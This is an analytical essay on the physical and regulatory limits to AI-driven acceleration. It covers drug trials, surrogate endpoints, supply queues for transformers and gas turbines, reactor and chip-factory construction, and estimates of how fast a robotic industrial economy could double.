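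Amodei doesn't treat AI as a tool for analysing data that people have collected. He imagines a virtual biologist who designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

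- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.
- Many began as small projects that few people thought promising.
- Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

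From this he concludes that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" about 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries must follow others, experiments take time, and too many things would have to work on the first try. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average pace at least as fast. These views are consistent if progress comes in successive rounds of about a year each, because AI could then pursue any number of research lines in parallel but could not shorten any of them.

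Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure its benefit. The event formula supports this point. Strong drugs also qualify for faster review. He expects a strong drug to take about a year from start to finish, and thinks a few such attempts, with many drugs in trials at once, would fit into 5 to 10 years. Better animal, cell or computer models could reduce the number of attempts.

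### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which won approval in nine months. He thinks about two months would have been enough.

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. Years of earlier research made the quick design possible, but an instant design would have saved only two days. Manufacturing, testing and review took the other eleven months.

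The COVID-19 vaccine trials moved quickly because the vaccines worked very well and the disease was common. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial of about 43,000 people in late July 2020. By mid-November, 170 participants had caught COVID-19 late enough for the vaccine to have taken effect, and 162 of them were in the placebo group. Governments also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another.

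Pfizer's two doses came three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. These remaining waits added up to about 12 weeks. Approval in two months would have required regulators to accept less safety data, which might have been the better choice during an epidemic but would have meant taking more risk.

The example also applies better to some diseases than to others. A trial could show within months that a drug restored memory in people who already had Alzheimer's disease. A drug that prevented the disease in healthy 60-year-olds could work just as well but still need many years of follow-up, because few of them would fall ill soon.

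### How much faster could the laboratory go?

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the limits in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a research project into nine tasks, only one of which, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They also collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. In one, a robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each.

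The speedups fell into two clusters. From the lower one, the researchers estimated that AI available at the time could make both thinking and physical work about 2 times faster. From the upper one, they estimated that future systems could make physical work up to 25 times faster and thinking up to 100 times faster. They applied a formula with the same structure as Amdahl's law to an imaginary 36-month project, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting a fixed time for something such as cells or a tumour to grow.

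| Speedup | Project length | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times for both | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 25 times for physical work only | 27.4 months | 1.3 times |
| 100 times for thinking only | 12.2 months | 3 times |
| 100 times for thinking, 25 times for physical work | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The fixed wait takes up 8% of the original project and 83% of the fastest one. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of replacing experiments with simulations, which might shorten the wait. The reported speedups may also be overstated, because many of them come from single tasks under good conditions. Part of the robot chemist's gain came from handling 16 samples in parallel, which increases the number of experiments per week but does not necessarily make a project finish sooner.

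The group also surveyed eight senior researchers about studies they had published, which had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one. All seven who rated the estimated speedup for experiment design thought it too high, and seven of eight thought the same of the estimates for generating hypotheses and for carrying out experiments. They found the estimates for paperwork more plausible, and four of seven accepted the figure for ethics approval. All eight said that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes time, and another that an experiment looking for an effect after three months lasts three months. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and experts can be too cautious about tools they have not used, but a better tool would not remove the time needed to collect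 the blood or the three-month wait.

Testing a drug in people involves much longer fixed waits than the laboratory project in the example. Suppose a ten-year clinical programme includes three years of dosing and follow-up that nobody can shorten. If everything else went 25 times faster, the programme would take about 3.3 years. If the fixed part were only one year, it would take about 1.4 years. A one-year programme therefore requires drugs whose effects appear within months.

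### Better drugs or faster trials?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and writes about drug development, replied in the Asimov Press essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. She notes that only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. Raising that share would not by itself make any trial shorter.

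Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats are such good predictors of which drugs will work that about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and depend partly on who happens to fall, so the trials need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

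The event formula includes the size of the effect but not the probability that the drug works. If AI makes a company 99% sure that its drug cuts fractures by 20%, a trial to prove it still needs 631 events. If AI finds a drug that cuts fractures by 80%, the trial needs about 13. Amodei relies mainly on larger effects, and Teslo is right that more certainty alone would not reduce the number of events needed.

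When companies learn from each failure before they try again, a higher success rate gets patients a treatment sooner, even though no single trial is faster. Companies need ten attempts on average for one success at a 10% success rate, but only two at 50%.

Slow trials also affect which diseases attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis which found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early measurements, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The analysis estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner increases research investment by 7% to 23%. AI that designs drugs cheaply could therefore widen the investment gap between diseases with quick trials and those with slow trials, such as ageing.

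Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, puts more weight on regulation than on biology. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee agrees and the company notifies the regulator, and industry leaders told her that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. She points to a baby known as KJ, whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, which regulatory requirements help to push up, prevent it. She also notes that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved.

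A delay is fixed, roughly, if it would remain even with unlimited money and everyone's agreement. By that test, much of the ten years is not fixed, because the gaps between trials and the wait for permission would disappear, though the months a drug needs to act would remain. Teslo's argument is therefore more a warning that people may not remove the avoidable delays than a case for physical limits.

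Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes how the San Francisco start-up Capable removed some delays by building a laboratory that can go from drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts is AI drug design. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Many delays in ordinary laboratories are queues, which organisation and money can shorten.

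An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a shortage of data that better organisation cannot fix. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a large, clean collection of shapes that biologists had already measured. No such collection exists for how a cancer develops inside a living person. Measuring what is in a cell usually kills it, so researchers cannot follow the same cell over time. The data must come from bodies that age and fall ill at their usual pace.

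In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that drugs typically spend seven to eight years passing through the regulatory system, and asks regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI-based methods. One such method is the synthetic control arm, in which a model of untreated patients replaces some or all of the comparison group, so a trial needs fewer volunteers. This shortens recruitment but not the time each treated patient takes to respond. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should require companies to test such models against real patient outcomes, not only against other models.

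### Surrogate endpoints

Teslo and Amodei agree on one remedy. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters. It can save both people and time. To detect a difference δ in a measurement that varies between people with a standard deviation of SD, each group needs about

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²·(SD/δ)²

participants. If cholesterol levels vary by 35 units and a drug lowers them by 50, eight people per group are enough, and the change appears within weeks. A trial that counted heart attacks might need thousands of people for years. Companies still test far more than 16 people, because they also need to look for side effects.

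Cholesterol has worked well as a surrogate. Inclisiran, a Novartis drug, stops the liver from making a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, and patients need only two injections a year after the first few months. European regulators approved it in 2020 and the FDA in 2021 because it lowered cholesterol, while a trial called ORION-4 was still testing whether it prevented heart attacks and strokes. In November 2026, nearly five years after the FDA's approval, HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) reported that it did, in a study of 16,124 patients. Novartis will not release the size of the benefit until it publishes the full results in 2027, according to Steinzor's *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial* (2026).

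Another Novartis drug, pelacarsen, lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. People who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks, so it looked like a good target. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a seven-year trial in more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease. Pelacarsen cut lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78% but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. If regulators had accepted the particle as a surrogate for those outcomes, doctors might have prescribed an ineffective drug for years.

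A surrogate can fail because it accompanies a disease without causing it, or because the drug has harmful effects that the measurement misses. It can also fail because the trial is too short. People who inherit low lipoprotein(a) have had low levels all their lives, whereas even seven years of treatment in a trial may not be enough to undo decades of damage.

Cholesterol was a safer choice because several kinds of drugs had already lowered it and prevented heart attacks in large trials. Trials have to wait for outcomes at least once before later drugs can skip the wait. According to Transformer, AI could help validate new surrogates, but the data would have to come from trials that run at today's pace.

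Not all of that time is fixed. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures, although the trials were already complete. The data was scattered among companies, no company had much reason to pay for a result its competitors could also use, and the approval process was long and unclear. AI could quickly search old trials for other surrogates if the companies shared the data.

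### Infecting volunteers

For some infections, researchers can run a human challenge trial instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. They give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them under medical supervision. In 2016 the FDA approved Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine for travellers, based on such a trial. Researchers gave cholera bacteria to 68 vaccinated and 66 unvaccinated volunteers. Protection against moderate or severe diarrhoea was 90% ten days after vaccination and 80% after three months. Travellers seldom catch cholera, so a trial that relied on natural infections would have needed a very large number of them.

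In 2021, British researchers deliberately gave young, healthy volunteers a tiny dose of the virus that causes COVID-19, though they weren't testing a vaccine. About half of the 34 volunteers whose results they analysed became infected. At that rate, a challenge trial of a strong vaccine would need fewer than 200 people and a few weeks.

Deliberately infecting volunteers works only when the infection begins soon after exposure and either doctors can treat it or the risk to young volunteers is low. Giving people cancer would be unethical, and would save no time if the cancer took ten years to grow. The results may not apply to older people, and a few hundred volunteers are too few to reveal a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. The trial would also have to run for five years to show whether protection lasts that long.

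### Ageing clocks

Ageing is the hardest case for trials, because the outcome that matters is how long people live. Drug developers therefore hope to use ageing clocks as surrogates for lifespan. The geneticist Steve Horvath published an influential one in 2013. It estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 places on their DNA and was typically off by less than four years. Later clocks estimate the risk of death or the speed of ageing instead.

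If a drug slowed such a clock and people then lived longer, researchers could use the clock to test other ageing drugs in a year or two. So far, though, different clocks can give different results for the same treatment. In an American trial called CALERIE, healthy adults cut their calorie intake for two years. One clock, which measures the pace of ageing, slowed by 2–3%, while two others that estimate biological age did not change significantly. Only a much longer study could show which of these clocks, if any, predicted a longer life.

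AI can build aging clocks that fit existing data better, but pelacarsen shows that a measurement that predicts disease may not respond usefully to a drug. Lifespan studies are faster in short-lived animals such as mice, which live two to three years. They take much longer in primates, and Transformer quotes Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, as saying that nobody can practically scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Amodei accepts a version of this limit. He thinks AI-assisted biology might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, but that people might not yet know it had succeeded.

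### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027, so even a strong drug with a 16-week outcome will have taken about seven years to reach a decision.

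Two other candidates are in phase 3:

| Drug | Disease | Trial | Main results expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | About 320 patients in China, one year of treatment | October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two trials of 786 people each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite it as a case where getting from discovery to a candidate ready for further testing took 18 months with AI, instead of the usual five to six years or more. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo.

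The company gave the first patient in its phase 3 trial a dose in September 2026 and will wait about 37 months from then for the main results, although each patient takes the drug for only 12 months. Recruitment will probably take up most of the other 25 months. If all 320 patients could start in the first month, the results might arrive two years earlier.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed, including a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last.

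The best recent comparison, in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), covers small companies. Over the latest three years, their AI-assisted programmes had a phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above that of similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, where trials first look closely at whether a drug works. Too few drugs have completed phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and Roland found no gain in overall speed. So far, AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of what they should act on, and the larger effects in Amodei's argument would mostly require better choices of target.

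## Why do power plants, grids and chip factories take years to build?

A large construction project can take ten years, as long as a new medicine. Medicines take that long partly because doctors must wait to see what happens to patients, but hardly any single step in construction has to last more than a few weeks or months. Most of a project's time goes to getting permission, waiting for scarce equipment and doing the work itself.

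### Queues for transformers and gas turbines

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and power plants and data centres cannot connect to the grid without one. The largest weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that American buyers now wait more than two years for a transformer, up from about six months four years ago. The highest-capacity units take up to four years from order to operation, according to pv magazine (2026).

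The average lead time for a transformer was about 50 weeks in 2021, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. By the second quarter of 2025 it was 128 weeks, according to the firm's *Mind the gap*. Transformers did not become physically harder to make in those four years, so at least 78 of the 128 weeks, or 61%, were probably spent waiting for a factory slot or for materials.

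Workers wrap a transformer's copper coils in paper for insulation and fit them around a steel core. They then dry everything for days in a heated vacuum chamber, because moisture weakens the insulation. The oil that fills the finished tank needs several more days to soak into the paper before high-voltage tests. Together these steps take perhaps two or three weeks, about 2% of the present lead time.

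Large gas turbines, which burn gas to drive generators, have an even longer queue. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power says lead times have grown from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. At least three of those five years are therefore spent in the queue.

The order book of the largest American maker leads to a similar date. GE Vernova (2026) reported in July that customers had ordered or reserved 116 gigawatts (GW) of turbines. The company expected to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises smoothly between those dates, the company will fill its present orders and reservations in early 2031. Its chief executive says it is already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine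 backlog climbs to 116 GW*). But the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026 (Jaffe, 2026). At that pace, the same orders and reservations would take almost ten years to fill.

The hardest parts to get are the rotor forgings and the blades nearest the flame, as Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports. A rotor starts as a hot steel ingot that a giant press squeezes into shape. The steel then goes through several rounds of heating and cooling, and heat crosses thick steel slowly. For a solid cylinder of radius R, the time constant is roughly

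τ = R²/(5.78·α)

where α, the rate at which heat spreads through hot steel, is about 7 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. A cylinder two metres across has a time constant of about seven hours, so its centre comes close to the furnace temperature in about a day. Several such rounds, plus the time for dissolved hydrogen to escape from the steel, add up to weeks.

Gas turbine blades must survive gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal, so foundries cast many of them as single crystals. They lower the mould out of the furnace at a few millimetres a minute. At 3 millimetres a minute, a half-metre blade takes about three hours. Only a limited number of foundries can do this, according to engineers at Penn State. Adding a foundry takes years because it needs furnaces, trained staff and the turbine maker's approval.

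### Power lines that wait for permission

SunZia is an 885-kilometre power line designed to carry electricity from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and began construction in 2023, with completion due in 2026. They spent most of the 17 years before construction getting permits, settling disputes over the route and finding customers. China built a line almost four times as long, from Xinjiang to Anhui, in about three years.

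The only obvious physical wait in building a power line is for the concrete under each tower to harden. Crews can pour hundreds of foundations while others are hardening, so this adds about a month to the whole line in total.

A finished power line can still be held up by the wait for transformers, which it needs at its ends. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) describes completed lines and substations left waiting. Dunlop has an interest in the matter, since he runs a company in the business and argues for more manufacturing, but the lead times support his account.

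### Nuclear reactors

The newest large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about 15 years to go from licence application to producing electricity. The owners applied in 2008 and received the licence in 2012. Workers poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013, and it began commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. Builders had started before engineers finished the detailed design, some prefabricated parts arrived with faults, and crews had to redo work. The reactor's designer, Westinghouse, also went bankrupt in 2017.

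Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 shows how much of that time was avoidable. It was sending power to the grid 39 months after builders poured its first concrete in November 1992. Although it was the first reactor of its type, its engineers had largely finished the design beforehand, its crews had worked on earlier reactors, and they lifted large prefabricated sections into place with a very big crane. Chinese builders now typically take five to six years to build a reactor.

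Start-up tests come closest to a fixed wait. Operators load the fuel, then raise the power in steps and check the plant at each step. Going from fuel loading to commercial operation took about nine months at Vogtle 3. It took under three months at Zhangzhou 1 in China, which belongs to a series of reactors that share a design. Operators who have started the same design several times find fewer surprises, so the wait depends partly on what they already know.

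### Chip factories

A chip factory needs more rounds of work in sequence than a power plant or grid, because it still doesn't make good chips when the building is finished and the machines work. A silicon wafer goes through around a thousand steps in about three months. Engineers then test the chips, find out which steps caused defects, adjust the machines and try again. If a new factory needs four such rounds in sequence, it takes about a year to start producing chips at an acceptable rate. Factories can process a few priority wafers in perhaps half the usual time, since wafers spend much of the three months waiting for a free machine. Better analysis could also find more of the defects in each round.

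Chip-making machines take time to deliver and install. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each arrives in about 250 crates, and around 250 engineers need six months to assemble the first one at a site.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built two factories abroad at about the same time. The one in Kumamoto, Japan, began mass production two years and eight months after construction started, with crews working around the clock. The one in Arizona took about a year longer, partly because the company could not find enough skilled installers, though the comparison isn't exact because the Arizona factory makes more advanced chips. Getting permission can add years before construction starts. Micron announced a memory-chip factory in New York State in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026.

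### How much of the time is physical?

The table gives rough times for each kind of project in the United States. The columns overlap, so they don't add up to the total, and the last column is part of the construction time.

| Project | Permission | Queue for scarce suppliers | Manufacture or construction | Steps with a physical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Almost none | 1–3 years | 6–12 months | 2–3 weeks |
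| Large gas-fired plant | 1–2 years | 3 years or more | 2–3 years | 1–3 months |
| Long power line | 5–15 years | 1–4 years | 2–3 years | 1–2 months |
| Nuclear reactor | 3–5 years | 2–4 years | 4–10 years | 6–12 months |
| Chip factory | A few months to 3 years | 1–2 years | 2–3 years | 6–12 months |

The physical minimum is a small part of the build time in every row. It is largest for chip factories and reactors, where people must run the finished plant to learn whether it works. Construction takes time because cranes, welders and bricklayers work at a limited speed, and only so many of them fit on a site. More shifts, more prefabrication and fewer mistakes all shorten it, and good planning helps with each.

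Projects also save time by overlapping steps. Some manufacturers have shipped large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts at the site, according to Power Magazine. The forged parts still arrived late, but crews built the rest of the plant in the meantime.

### Record-fast projects

Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 working days, or about eight months, from January to September 2019. A large car factory more often takes two years.

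Several conditions helped Tesla build its Shanghai factory quickly. Tesla already made the same car in California, so it didn't have to invent the product or the production process. The site was flat and empty, and Shanghai had many parts suppliers and experienced builders. The local government wanted the factory enough to issue permits in stages, so crews could start on one part while officials reviewed another. The city's power company connected the site during construction.

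The AI company xAI moved even faster with Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 it installed 100,000 AI chips there and had them running within 122 days. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a project of that size would normally take about four years, including three for planning.

xAI avoided the construction of a building by moving into an empty appliance factory. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them before it had an air-pollution permit, arguing that temporary machines didn't need one, and residents and environmental groups objected. It also got early access to chips that other companies were queueing for. An ordinary data-centre building takes about two years, as Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, estimates, and the building is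 no longer the slowest part.

These records show that construction can be much quicker than usual when the design, site, permits and equipment are all available on the first day. They are weaker evidence of how fast a whole industry could grow, because a company can go to the front of the turbine queue only by moving others back, and Memphis had one empty factory of the right kind.

### Why suppliers do not expand at once

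Turbine makers could shorten the queue by building more factories, but none of the big ones had announced a new factory by March 2025, according to *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom* (McDonnell, 2025). They were wary because of the early 2000s, when cheap gas set off a rush for turbines but the market soon filled up, leaving them with cancelled orders, unsold machines and empty factory space. Bill Newsom, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in the Americas, expected this to happen again on a smaller scale. He thought technology companies were holding places in the queue by ordering turbines they would never need. Mitsubishi planned to raise output by about 30%, less than its orders called for.

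Siemens Energy was also cautious because it had expanded its wind turbine business quickly a few years earlier, and the resulting breakdowns cost it billions of dollars.

Gas turbine makers have since become more willing to expand. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* covers 44 assembly plants and finds that announced expansions would raise world capacity by more than half, to 102 GW a year by 2030. Nearly all of the big three manufacturers' share of the increase comes from enlarging existing plants, which is quicker and less risky than building new ones. BloombergNEF also warns of a glut if AI's demand for power weakens or batteries get cheaper.

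Slow construction makes suppliers less willing to expand, because a boom may end before a new factory has earned back its cost. Suppose a blade foundry costs $500 million, takes three years to build and then earns $100 million a year for as long as the boom lasts. The owner would break even eight years after deciding to build. If the boom ended six years after the decision, the foundry would have earned only $300 million and the owner would lose $200 million. If the foundry had taken one year to build, it would have earned $500 million by then and the owner would have lost nothing.

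Every company further up the supply chain faces the same decision. BloombergNEF finds that production is now limited before final assembly, by the supply of blades, forgings, special alloys, generators and skilled labour. Brun (2025), an executive at a maker of industrial machinery, adds that the gas pipelines and compressor stations for new power plants can take longer to build than the plants themselves. Investment in any one link is wasted if the next link does not invest too. According to Tuddenham, a single American mill makes the special steel for transformer cores.

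Even if everyone expanded at once, each step would still depend on the one before it. Suppose a new foundry takes three years to build, casting and finishing the first set of blades takes six months, assembling the turbine takes another six, and installing and testing it takes one year. The sequence takes five years, and building the rest of the power plant in parallel does not shorten it. Spending more now cannot remove the wait for the foundry, though paying for it three years earlier could have.

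Customers can also take on the risk. Newsom suggested long-term supply contracts, which would help manufacturers persuade shareholders to pay for more capacity. Reservations have since become common. S&P Global reported in June that Siemens Energy had sold its output until its 2028 financial year and expected to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average.

### What money has bought in the data-centre boom

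The boom in AI data centres is a good test of how quickly the physical economy responds to spending, because few buyers have ever wanted equipment so badly or been so able to pay for it. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and the computers inside them.

Orders have risen much faster than output. Cavada told S&P Global that customers now ask for more than 100 GW of gas-fired capacity a year, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic, and that the limit is the supply chain, not demand or capital. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites Wood Mackenzie's figures of 110 GW of orders at the end of 2025 and factory capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year. If orders stay above 100 GW a year, the queue will keep growing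 until about 2030, even if every expansion that BloombergNEF lists finishes on time.

Much of the money went to higher prices. By early 2025, the price of gas turbines had tripled within a few years, according to a power company chief executive whom McDonnell quotes. Oil & Gas 360 (2026), using BloombergNEF data, reports that the most efficient type of gas-fired plant cost 49% more in 2025 than in 2023, and that its lead time rose from three and a half years to five.

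Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Tuddenham, expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium, which could leave small utilities waiting behind data-centre companies. Other companies order early. Chevron bought seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell Microsoft their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. This saved Chevron two years, but it would not help if every company did it, because the factories would produce no more turbines.

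Dvorkin and his colleague Boyu Yao estimate that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, or about 25% short if trade with unstable partners also breaks down. If demand grows only modestly, they expect there to be enough transformers. Power Magazine cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the shortfall was already 30% in 2025. Manufacturers have to decide how much to build while forecasts differ this widely.

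Developers who cannot get standard equipment are buying substitutes. They are looking for used turbines, and orders for turbines below 20 megawatts reached a record in 2025. Some have turned to piston engines or to turbines derived from jet engines, although the latter need parts that airlines also want. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, finds that developers are adopting flexible operation and technologies they once thought too unwieldy. Shortages of skilled labour and local opposition threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, he reports.

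Over two or three years, very large sums of money changed which buyers were served first, raised prices and led to some useful workarounds, but the output of the main equipment grew slowly. The effect should be greater over five years, because new capacity takes about that long to build. The test is a limited guide to what advanced AI could do, because human welders, engineers and planners did almost all the work, and their scarcity was part of the problem.

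### Why old equipment stays in use

New equipment adds to or replaces a stock that took decades to build. More than 70% of American power lines are over 20 years old, according to figures Tuddenham cites. Large transformers and power plants often last about 40 years, so if their ages are evenly spread, owners replace about 2.5% of them each year.

Suppose engineers invent a better power plant today and nobody builds any other kind afterwards. If plants last 40 years and the total stock stays the same size, the new kind will make up 25% of it after ten years and 50% after 20. If the stock grows by 3% a year, and has long done so, the new kind will make up 37% after ten years and 65% after 20, because a growing stock needs more new plants each year. Computers are replaced much faster. If servers last five years, half of those in a data centre would be of the new kind after two and a half years.

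Owners keep old power plants because their construction is already paid for. They compare the old plant's running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run. A new one costs $25 to run and $20 to build, spread over its lifetime output, for a total of $45. The new design is much better for anyone who needs another plant, but replacing a working old one would waste $10 on every megawatt-hour. Scrapping the old plant early makes sense only if the full cost of the new one falls below $35.

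Advanced AI and cheap robots might lower the cost that far. Owners would then want to replace everything at once, and factory capacity would limit the pace. Replacing the whole stock in five years means building 20% of it each year, eight times the normal rate. The factories would then get almost no replacement orders for 35 years, until the first of the new plants wore out. A supplier who expanded eightfold would face the bust that turbine makers fear, unless demand kept growing or the factories could make something else.

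Owners can also improve equipment without replacing it. Inlet fogging, for example, sprays fine water droplets into a gas turbine's air intake, which cools the air and makes it denser, so the turbine produces more power. Power Magazine reports that an American research institute for the power industry and a government laboratory are studying upgrades that could raise the output of some existing units by 10% or more. Dvorkin and Yao suggest cheap sensors that measure the load on each transformer in real time, which would let utilities run them closer to their true limits. These methods work on machines already connected to the grid, so they avoid the queue for new ones.

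## How fast could a fully automated economy double itself?

Factories can make more cranes and furnaces, but not more welders or electricians. If robots could do these workers' jobs, factories could make robots that build more factories, which would make still more robots. This could lead to very fast growth, known as an industrial explosion. Its speed depends on how long the whole system of mines, power plants, factories and robots takes to produce a copy of itself.

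A system that copies itself at a steady rate λ grows as exp(λt), so it doubles every 0.69/λ years. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years, and at 70% it takes about one.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Forethought guesses could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be about three times better run, and people who had lost office jobs would roughly double the manual workforce. Next, robots replace the human workers and begin copying themselves. Last, the machines become extremely small, because small things take less time to build.

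The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought made two rough estimates of how fast it could double with today's technology, once AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

For the first, it compared what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and machinery they use. If all that value went into more buildings and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI would cut this to a year or less.

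The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker, it does work worth $240,000 a year and repays its cost in five months. But a fast-growing fleet would need new factories, and building those in weeks would cost far more than building them in a year or two. After allowing for this and for cheaper thinking, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year. It calls the note rough and in one place widens the estimate to a few years.

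Growth would then speed up, because things get cheaper as people make more of them. Based on the records of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed. After 30 doublings, which would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 trillion, a single doubling would take less than nine hours.

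Besides that extrapolation, Forethought looks at how fast living things copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to direct the building of complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats take about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double that fast, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. The answer depends largely on which animal is chosen, since an elephant herd needs about ten years to double. Flies also start from ripe fruit that a plant has made, whereas a self-copying industry has to start from ore and sunlight.

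### The growth rate in government statistics

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, started from input-output tables rather than analogies in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The US government uses these tables to record what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars, and another the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

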